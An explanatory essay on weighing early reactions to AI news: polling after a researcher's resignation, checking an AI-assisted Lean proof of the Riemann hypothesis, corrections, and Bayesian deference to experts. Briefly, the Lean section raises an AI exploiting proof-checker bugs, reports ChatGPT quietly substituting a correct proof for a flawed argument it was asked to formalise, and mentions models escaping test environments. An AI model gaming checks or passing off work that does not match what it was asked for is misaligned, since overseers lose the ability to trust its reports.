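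Some polls suggest a larger shift. YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Concern probably did rise that month, but Americans had been getting more worried for years. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). September also brought other AI news, including a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll said they had followed news of that kind. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate Coxon's effect from Amodei's.

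Interviewing the same people again would help a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a largely unchanged group of about 1,300 adults the same questions about AI in both the spring and summer of 2026. Another round could show which of them changed their minds after September, and whether they had heard of Coxon.

A better test would be a randomised experiment in which researchers showed the thread to half of a sample and an unrelated post to the other half, then asked everyone YouGov's question. They would need about 4,200 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. A third group could read the same words without learning who Coxon was or what he gave up, which would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of who made it, much as Huber and colleagues did with the Nobel laureate's paper. But the experiment wouldn't reproduce a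 week of hearing the same warning from friends, newsreaders and senators, and that repetition may have mattered more than the thread itself.

### Whether people cared more

People can believe that AI might end humanity without treating it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both.

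That left a lot of room for AI to rise as a priority even if nobody's beliefs changed, and the thread may have had its largest effect on the public by contributing to that rise. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research as suggesting that AI's public prominence grew more in one week that September than in the whole previous year. The claim is second-hand and comes without figures. Even after rapid growth from a base as low as 6%, AI could still rank far behind most other issues. The claim also covers the effect of all that week's news, not just the thread, and the increase may fade as quickly as it came.

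Still, it makes sense that a viral post would work this way. Most people had probably heard the idea that AI could kill everyone, if only from films. Coxon gave them a reason to think about it that week, though little new evidence for it.

### What politicians and opponents did

The political reaction is easier to date than the change in opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for tools to slow development |
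| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours slowing down and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 10 September | US senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell"; a former UK Treasury minister calls for a treaty on superintelligence |
| By 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 14 September | President Trump dismisses fears of an AI takeover as a hoax |

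Cruz's remark is among the responses most closely tied to the thread, since it came within about two days and Lichtenberg reports it as part of the reaction. In Britain, a Labour MP also proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Other events are less closely tied to the thread. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but Lichtenberg doesn't say the thread prompted it. Pachocki had argued for a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned, and Hendrix connects the industry's calls for moderation to the summer's break-ins. Amodei might well have published the same essay if Coxon had stayed.

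None of these responses was a new law. A senator who calls something scary has committed himself to very little. The thread's effect on policy may depend on whether people are still paying attention when legislators have something to vote on.

Opponents also organised quickly. Johnston collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, is a "doomer cult". Others were that AI safety is linked to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine long predated the resignation, and each spiked immediately after it. The accounts included political groups tied to the AI industry and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of them.

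Johnston concludes that industry insiders and political groups did much to drive the backlash. They do have a financial interest, but a sudden spike in criticism doesn't prove they coordinated, because people who already dislike a movement will react at the same time when it does well. The same caution applies to the accusation that Coxon's supporters were part of a paid campaign. Johnston also found the posts he counted by searching for these attacks, so his counts can't show how large the backlash was compared with the support. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as hype that helped AI companies.

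The backlash reached the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump told reporters on 14 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that there could be guardrails, but his administration rejected calls for a slowdown. It had already favoured racing China before Coxon resigned, so the thread may have affected only how loudly the administration defended that policy.

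## When checking can replace trust

Nobody could check Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence, so people had to decide how far to trust him. Ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The claim also sounded incredible, but strangers confirmed it within about a day.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the simplest version of the hypothesis: the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what it would be if each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. That rule gives about 78,600 primes up to a million, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the gap never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

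Mathematicians had good reason to doubt the announcement. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But this one consisted of about 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean, with no accompanying paper.

### What Lean does

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematics, that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). People use it to write formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a *formal proof* is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the fundamental rules of logic. Ordinary papers skip steps that readers can supposedly fill in, and mistakes in those steps often go unnoticed. A formal proof includes every step, and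 a small program called the *kernel* rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it, unlike the finance reviewers who were kinder to a paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that seem to express this but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those lines as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake would be worse, because it could make a famous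 problem easy and let a trivial proof pass.

### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard posted four questions to ask before believing that Lean had confirmed a result. He had in mind the 722 papers that OpenAI had put out in October, nearly half of them with some Lean code. People were saying either that the code guaranteed the papers were correct or that it guaranteed nothing. His questions turned out to be the right ones to ask about the Riemann proof.

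One remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. In around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. The Riemann proof was unusually strong on this point because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. The statements of other famous theorems are harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

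Another question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. This can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 cores. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day of its release, according to his public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Dozens of people had done the same by the next day.

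Code that compiles might still prove something other than the advertised theorem, for instance if a definition has changed somewhere in 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing the official statement and using only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proved and found them identical.

Lean itself could still have a bug. For years people had found very few serious ones, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them and the number found spiked, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some mathematicians began to wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has never seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The standard safeguard is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to all have the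 same bug. Breitner had also just finished a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions one by one in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

### What experts said while the checks were running

Several well-known people reacted before that statement came out. The times below come from Sutherland's log and the posts themselves. Terence Tao's post was titled *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026).

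| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 Nov, 16:43 | Sutherland finishes compiling the code |
| 17:19 | Tao's post |
| 18:17 | Lean's own kernel finishes rechecking every file |
| 18:29 | Aaronson's post |
| 19:05 | An independent checker accepts the whole proof |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts it and confirms that the statement is the right one |
| 22:05 | Sutherland's log lists two checks as still running |
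| 21 Nov, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |

Aaronson wrote that he was "not 100% sure, but my bet is that the proof will stand". He noted that past bugs in Lean had let people prove that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining bugs. But he saw no sign of that here, and he added that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had.

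That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least for OpenAI's October papers. Three of the 432 without Lean code have turned out to be wrong. If the 290 with Lean code were just as unreliable, there would still be about a 13% chance that nobody had found an error in them. Aaronson also counted other companies' AI results, and the best reason to trust Lean is how it works. Still, he had identified the right thing to worry about. A checker that doesn't share the Lean kernel's code accepted the proof 36 minutes after he posted.

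Tao listed three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as an enormous Lean file. He described his impression of the method as coming from "very initial analysis". He gave no odds that the proof would survive, but sent readers to the online thread where people were checking it.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, called the result "an historic moment" in a Scientific American article. His log is much drier and more useful. It gives a result for each check, including "no verdict yet" for Lean's slowest kernels. It also includes awkward details that a promoter might have left out. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, and another timed out on five files before passing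 them with a higher limit. Sutherland posted the files and the commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the fastest check, which had taken under four minutes on his machine, instead of relying on his word.

### What the checks did not cover

Alpöge mentioned in a footnote to his announcement that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages. Readers couldn't confirm this by checking the Lean code. They needed the document, which he hadn't released. Torres reported the figure as fact. Marcus (2026) did the same in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He called the length "hardly elegant" and used it to argue that the result might not be very useful or innovative.

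On Monday 23 November Alpöge said on X that the page count was a joke. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. It isn't clear what the joke was. Alpöge wrote that he had gone "off the Lean to lengthmaxx", which could mean that he really did generate 250,000 pages because he found big numbers funny. Either way, the figure didn't show how long the argument needs to be. People probably believed it because it came in the same announcement as a claim that was passing every test.

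The checks couldn't show how much of the work was Alpöge's either. Marcus wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone, and that Alpöge had guided the process for months. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge said he had steered the work to the right starting point but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". These accounts are compatible, but both depend on what Alpöge chose to tell people, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. To test them, Anthropic could publish the full record of the sessions, or let other mathematicians give the same model the same starting ideas and see how far it gets.

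People disagreed most about what the proof implied for AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat that led to little else. He pointed out that Alpöge and Claude had relied on Lean and Mathlib's two million lines of code, and that medicine and business have nothing similar.

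Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that these methods work best where a computer can check whether an answer is right. They disagree about how much important work is like that, especially in AI research. Some AI research is, since anyone can time whether a change makes a model train faster, but deciding which experiments are worth running may not be. A formal proof about prime numbers can't settle this. Both men posted their reactions within days of the proof, and those reactions deserve the same caution as any other forecast.

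### When the checked proof isn't the written one

Many AI results now come as a paper together with a Lean version. Lean can accept the code even when the paper's proof is wrong, though readers naturally assume that it can't. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to turn the bad argument into Lean code that compiled, ChatGPT wrote a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it even though the original argument was still wrong.

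Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler version of this in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different form and a different proof in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is true, and they don't say that OpenAI's paper contains an error, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, though this gives little indication of how often translations of real papers go wrong.

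The Riemann proof avoided the problem because there was no paper for the Lean code to match. A mismatch will become possible once someone writes a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only that the theorem is true and the formal proof is valid. They left other mathematicians to explain the new ideas, which Aaronson expects to take years.

A second proof, in the traditional form, came out on the same day. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found with the help of various AI models. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

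AI tools have made it much quicker to find a mistake in a long proof, but confirming that a written proof is right still takes longer. If the models had found nothing in Masullo's draft, readers would have learned only that it had no mistakes of the kind that models can find in eight hours. The problems they did find may also be fixable.

### How long different claims take to check

Most first reactions to AI news are about things that a proof assistant's kernel can't check. The times in this table are rough estimates for cases where someone is trying to find out the answer.

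| Kind of claim | What would answer it | Realistic time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Several independent checkers, plus experts who vet the statement | A day or two; weeks or longer if the statement needs new definitions |
| Benchmark score | Outsiders rerun the test | Days to weeks after the model's release |
| Product demonstration | Outsiders try the product on tasks they choose | Days to a month or two after release |
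| Effect on productivity | Randomised trials | Six months to two years |
| Forecast of catastrophe | The deadline passes, and even then only partly | Years to decades |

Outsiders can confirm a benchmark score quickly, but they can't easily tell whether the model saw the questions during training or whether a higher score makes it more useful. Whether they can check a demonstration depends mostly on access. Moltbook was open to anyone, and within days a security company showed that its numbers meant little. Outsiders can't start checking a model that a company has demonstrated but not released.

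Claims about productivity take longer to check because researchers have to recruit people, give them real work and wait for them to finish it. METR's second trial of AI coding tools still had no clear result in 2026. By then many programmers had moved on to newer tools, so even a clear result would have been out of date.

Forecasts of catastrophe are by far the hardest to check. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and another gives 0.1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance that this won't happen, and the second 99.9%. If people are still alive after ten years, the likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, so someone who started at even odds between the two should now favour the second by 1.11 to 1. That difference is too small for the sceptic to fairly claim to have won, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to check the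 forecasts. Such forecasts are therefore worth judging by intermediate claims that people can test sooner, such as whether models break out of test environments or whether a method for controlling them works.

How long checking takes also depends on how many people care. People reached a verdict on the Riemann proof so quickly partly because it was the most famous problem in mathematics and dozens of them stopped other work to check it. When Buzzard wrote his post, OpenAI's October papers had been public for weeks, and for many of them nobody had systematically run the same tests. He had no reason to think the papers would fail. But a claim that people could check in an afternoon is no more certain than any other until someone checks it.

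### Whether corrections catch up

A correct answer also has to reach the people who heard the wrong one. The best evidence on this comes from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users propose a correction to a misleading post. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They compared the posts that got a public note with a blend of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but the notes prevented only about 12% of reposts over a post's whole life. Together, these figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note appeared.

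In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts in general. They concluded that notes probably appear too late to reduce engagement while posts are spreading fastest. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that over 90% of proposed notes had never become public, and that those that did took an average of 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022. A minority of very late notes may account for much of that average.

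People who see a correction generally accept it. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. So getting people to see a correction seems harder than getting them to accept it. These studies mostly concern politics and health, though, and a note works best on a plain error of fact. A note could have corrected Weil's post about the Erdős problems, but people who usually disagree are unlikely to agree on a note about whether a proof brings dangerous AI closer.

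Coverage of the Riemann story picked up some corrections but missed others. By 28 November, five days after Alpöge explained the joke, Landymore was telling readers that the proof didn't run to 250,000 pages. For comparison, the article cited a rival human-written paper of under 1,000 pages, evidently Masullo's, but didn't mention that readers had been reporting problems in that draft since the day it appeared.

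## How much weight a first reaction deserves

When a company announces a new AI result and a famous researcher calls it a major advance, readers may have to decide how far to believe the researcher before anyone has checked the result. How much weight the reaction deserves depends less on the researcher's brilliance than on how often they praise results that turn out to be minor.

### From praise to probability

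Suppose that 5% of the AI results that companies announce with fanfare are major advances, meaning that most specialists still consider them important a year later. Suppose also that an expert publicly praises 90% of major advances and 30% of lesser results. Out of 1,000 announcements, 50 are major advances, and the expert praises 45 of them. The expert also praises 285 of the 950 lesser results. So of the 330 results the expert praises, 45 are major advances, or about 14%.

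Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. Praise is three times as likely for a major advance as for a lesser result, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. The chance of a major advance has nearly tripled, but the result is still probably a lesser one.

If three such experts praise the result, a reader who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 3 three times, gets 27 to 19, and concludes that there is a 59% chance of a major advance. But if all three watched the same demonstration and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 1.154 independent experts under the formula for the effective number of voices. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to the power of 1.154, or about 3.55, which gives a 16% chance.

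This correction is approximate because the formula applies to averages of numerical scores, and praise is closer to a yes or a no. But a model in which the three experts share a single verdict 80% of the time and judge separately the rest of the time gives almost the same answer, with a likelihood ratio of 3.53 and a chance that is again 16%. The two extra experts raise the chance by about two percentage points, compared with 45 if a reader treated all three verdicts as independent.

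### Whose praise means more

All these inputs are invented, and the result depends much more on how often the expert praises lesser results than on how often they praise major advances. If the expert praised every major advance instead of 90% of them, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. If they praised 15% of lesser results instead of 30%, praise would raise the chance of a major advance to 24%. If they praised 45%, it would raise the chance to only about 10%.

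The table compares four imaginary speakers, all starting from the same 5%. The last column is for someone who has looked at the result and isn't impressed.

| Speaker | Praises major advances | Praises lesser results | Chance after praise | Chance if unimpressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Praises nearly everything | 98% | 90% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Rarely impressed | 40% | 4% | 34% | 3.2% |
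| Has used the system privately for weeks | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |

Praise from the person who is rarely impressed is stronger evidence of a major advance than praise from anyone else in the table. Their lack of enthusiasm means little, because they are unenthusiastic about nearly everything, including most major advances. For the person who praises nearly everything, disappointment is more informative than praise.

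The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. If a critic dismisses 95% of lesser results and 80% of major advances, another dismissal lowers the chance that a result is a major advance only from 5% to 4.2%, so a reader learns little from it. If the critic examines a result and doesn't dismiss it, the chance rises to 17%. When someone warns about the dangers of a new model, a reader would ask how often that person has given similar warnings about models that turned out to be harmless.

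Using a model privately makes a person's reaction more informative only if it affects what they say. Someone who has tried a model for weeks has seen its failures, so they should praise weak systems less often, and the table assumes they do. If an employee would praise the model however badly it performed, their praise is no evidence that it is good, even after months of private access.

A reader has to estimate these rates from an expert's past reactions, and the estimates will be rough. If the expert praised six of the 20 lesser results they commented on, the estimated rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The chance of a major advance after praise could then be anywhere from 8% to 28%, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

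The calculation assumes that the reader picked the expert before knowing what the expert would say. If the reader instead sees only the most favourable of ten experts' independent judgements, that judgement will be praise 97% of the time for a lesser result and almost always for a major one. Seeing it therefore barely moves the reader's estimate from 5%.

The prior deserves as much thought as the expert. Praise from a typical expert raises a prior from 1% to only 3%, but from 20% to 43%. One way to choose a prior is to list similar announcements from a year or two ago and count how many still look important. That count can go out of date quickly. By late November 2026, anyone who had followed the year's AI proofs, from the unit distance conjecture onwards, had good reason to start well above 5% for a mathematical result from a leading laboratory.

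### How much one's own view should count

So far, the reader's own opinion has counted only as part of the prior. Someone who has read the paper or tried the model has more evidence. People who write about deference disagree about how much weight that person's view should get when it conflicts with an expert's.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) implies that a first reaction deserves very little weight. In its example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is only 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because neither is more likely to be right. Adam knows as much as the outsider does about their abilities, so he should say 60% too. If he leaned towards his own answer, he would be counting his reasons twice, since his 80% already reflects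 them.

Lewis thinks a layperson who disagrees with an expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view. He compares the layperson's judgment to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial. He also thinks that people who believe they have found a decisive flaw in the experts' view have usually found something the experts already know. A student fresh from an introductory economics course may see a conclusive argument against the minimum wage, but the economists who are divided over it already know that argument.

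His best practical argument is that contrarians have poor track records. He thinks more mavericks turned out to be wrong than right, though people remember the ones who were right. Even the most successful contrarians he knows of are wrong most of the time, although they are right more often than chance would predict. He gives no count to support this impression, but it fits what Denrell and Fang found about bold forecasters.

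Splitting the difference suits Adam and Beatrice because they have the same evidence. When people have different evidence, it can understate what that evidence supports when combined. Suppose two researchers both start at 50%, test a model on unrelated tasks, and each become 70% confident that it is a major advance. Each test has a likelihood ratio of 2.33, so together the tests imply odds of about 5.4 to 1. The best combined estimate is therefore 84%, higher than either researcher's own.

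Modesty mainly harms the group, as Lewis admits. In Lewis's example, Adam sticks to 80%, while Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% and announces the new figure. Charlie, whose own view is also 40%, averages it with the two figures he has heard and gets 60%. The three original opinions average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because half of Beatrice's answer came from Adam, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

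Modest people may also stop gathering evidence. A comment on Lewis's essay describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average of earlier guesses. Individuals did best when that average made up about 78% of their guess. But a group that does this eventually needs about 23 times as many people to halve the error in its average, compared with four times as many if everyone reports only what they observed.

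Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people should have more confidence in their own reasoning. His best argument is that they should use everything they know about their own reliability, including how they reached an opinion. In his view, being modest means ignoring those details and thinking of yourself as just another person who believes they reason well. He compares this to dreaming. Suppose a third of the people who believe they are awake are asleep. Someone who considered only that figure would conclude that they had a one-in-three chance of being asleep, however wide awake they were.

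Yudkowsky defers to people when he has seen evidence that he should. He once spent about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise. The script failed, and he became reluctant to disagree with Salamon when she had already heard his reasons. Outsiders judging by reputation would have backed Yudkowsky, who had the more impressive public record at the time.

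The main problem with his approach is that anyone can claim to be an exception. Yudkowsky warns of this himself in *Living in an Inadequate World*, describing people who dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system. He tells careless readers, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Someone who dismissed the October 2025 Erdős claim because they believed OpenAI exaggerates everything was right that weekend. The same reasoning would have led them to dismiss the company's unit distance proof seven months later.

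### Keeping two numbers

One compromise is to state an independent impression separately from a final view. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) tries to keep track of both, says which one he is reporting, and uses the final view to make decisions. The imaginary mathematician who moved from 5% to 50% because of Weil's position would tell her friends both numbers. They could then combine her 5% with other people's impressions without counting Weil's position twice.

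Lewis's solution to Charlie's problem is for everyone to announce the view they would hold if they relied only on their own judgment. Yudkowsky recommends much the same for public discussion, so the two disagree mostly about what people should privately believe.

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes the problems with long chains of deference. People at the end of the chain have little contact with the person who first formed the view, and may not know how many people reached it independently. If that person changes their mind, the news takes time to travel down the chain. Cotton-Barratt would rather a whole community openly relied on one expert report or prediction market, because then everyone could see where the belief came from.

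Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes believing something because an expert probably knows better from going along with it because a boss has decided. An employee can work on the assumption that a product is a breakthrough without believing it. The two are easy to confuse at work because the boss often does know more, and senior people like to hear that others have independently reached the same conclusions as them. Some of the OpenAI staff who repeated Weil's claim may have been in this position.

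*The problem of graceful deference* (2025) describes a case from AI safety. A researcher who worked on decision theory in 2016 used to justify that choice with a long argument about how it would help people control AI. The researcher now wishes they had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that they were interested in the subject and had some ability in mathematics. Yudkowsky, the community's best-known thinker, encouraged people to trust their own reasoning, but many deferred to him without saying so and therefore made the same mistakes. The researcher thinks these people put too much effort into technical work and too little into persuading the public not to build dangerous AI.

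The best argument for keeping two numbers is that the person can act on the more accurate one while others can still learn from the less accurate one. The main drawback is that the two are hard to keep apart, a worry raised by two commenters on Aird's post. A researcher who has read Karpathy's opinion of a new model can't find out what they would have thought without it. Journalists may also quote whichever number makes the better headline.

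How much to defer probably depends on a person's role. Emrik, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's essay, suggests that people making important decisions should use every opinion they can get, while experts should mostly ignore one another's conclusions so that others can safely rely on those conclusions. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, similarly defends modesty for people with limited abilities who work together, as jurors do. Most readers of AI news have no special evidence, so Lewis's advice will usually give them more accurate private beliefs. Someone who has run the searches or built the website has good reason to speak up even when a more famous person disagrees.

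### Ways of combining several experts

The simplest way to combine several experts' numerical estimates is to average them with equal weights. This needs no information about the experts, and it works because some guess too high and others too low. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an exercise in which Jack Soll asks a class how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. One person's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35 and the average of three by $30. The class average was $70, and the right answer is $69. Adding a second person helps as much as going from ten people to fifty.

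Most people underrate how much averaging forecasts reduces error. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about a committee whose five members forecast film attendance, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Sixty-seven of the adults expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30. If the members' errors were independent and followed bell curves, it would be off by only about 15. The best member alone would be off by 10, but the committee would have to know who that was.

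Past success is an unreliable guide to how much weight someone's first reaction deserves. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, he ranked 34th in forecasting economic growth and 32nd for inflation, out of roughly 50 economists.

Mannes and colleagues therefore proposed ranking people by past accuracy and averaging only the top three to six. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts of the American economy from 1969 to 2009. The small groups almost always beat the top-ranked person and often beat the whole crowd. In the version published in 2014, they extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommended groups of five. The right size varies, however. In the economists' survey, the ten with the best records over the previous five quarters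 beat the full panel, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a stricter method that tests experts before combining their answers. Each expert answers the real questions along with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

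The test is harsh. In a simplified version of the calculation, a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges would have four or fewer contain the truth only about once in 7,000 tries. Many of the professionals in the calibration studies did roughly that badly, so they would have had almost no influence on the final answer.

Weights can also introduce errors, especially when the organiser has little data to base them on. Huang, Broomell and Golman note in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that an equally weighted average varies less than one with weights fitted by ordinary regression. Equal weights are therefore a sensible choice until people have built up decent track records.

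### When the majority is missing something

Averages and majority votes can fail when only a few people know the crucial fact. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure.

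They also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that got more votes than predicted. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree, while people who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outvoted. The correct answer, "no", therefore got more votes than the average prediction, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

This might have worked on the Erdős claim. Suppose 100 mathematicians had voted on whether GPT-5 had found ten new solutions, with 70 saying yes and 30 saying no. The 70 predict that 90% will say yes. The 30 know what "open" means on Bloom's site but expect few others to know, so they predict 75%. The average prediction is 85.5%, the actual vote is 70%, and "no" wins despite losing the vote. (The figures are invented.)

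Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, including 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art questions best illustrate why a majority can fail. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the panel's majority got such works right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and this shared knowledge was counted once for every person in the vote.

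The method needs no past records and works even on questions nobody can settle. But it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and voters can manipulate it by lying about what they expect others to say. Committed minorities can also distort its results. If 10% of people hold a fringe belief for bad reasons and everyone else thinks only 3% do, the belief may come out as surprisingly popular, because the method assumes that people understand how votes depend on the truth. Such minorities are easy to imagine among both AI enthusiasts and AI critics.

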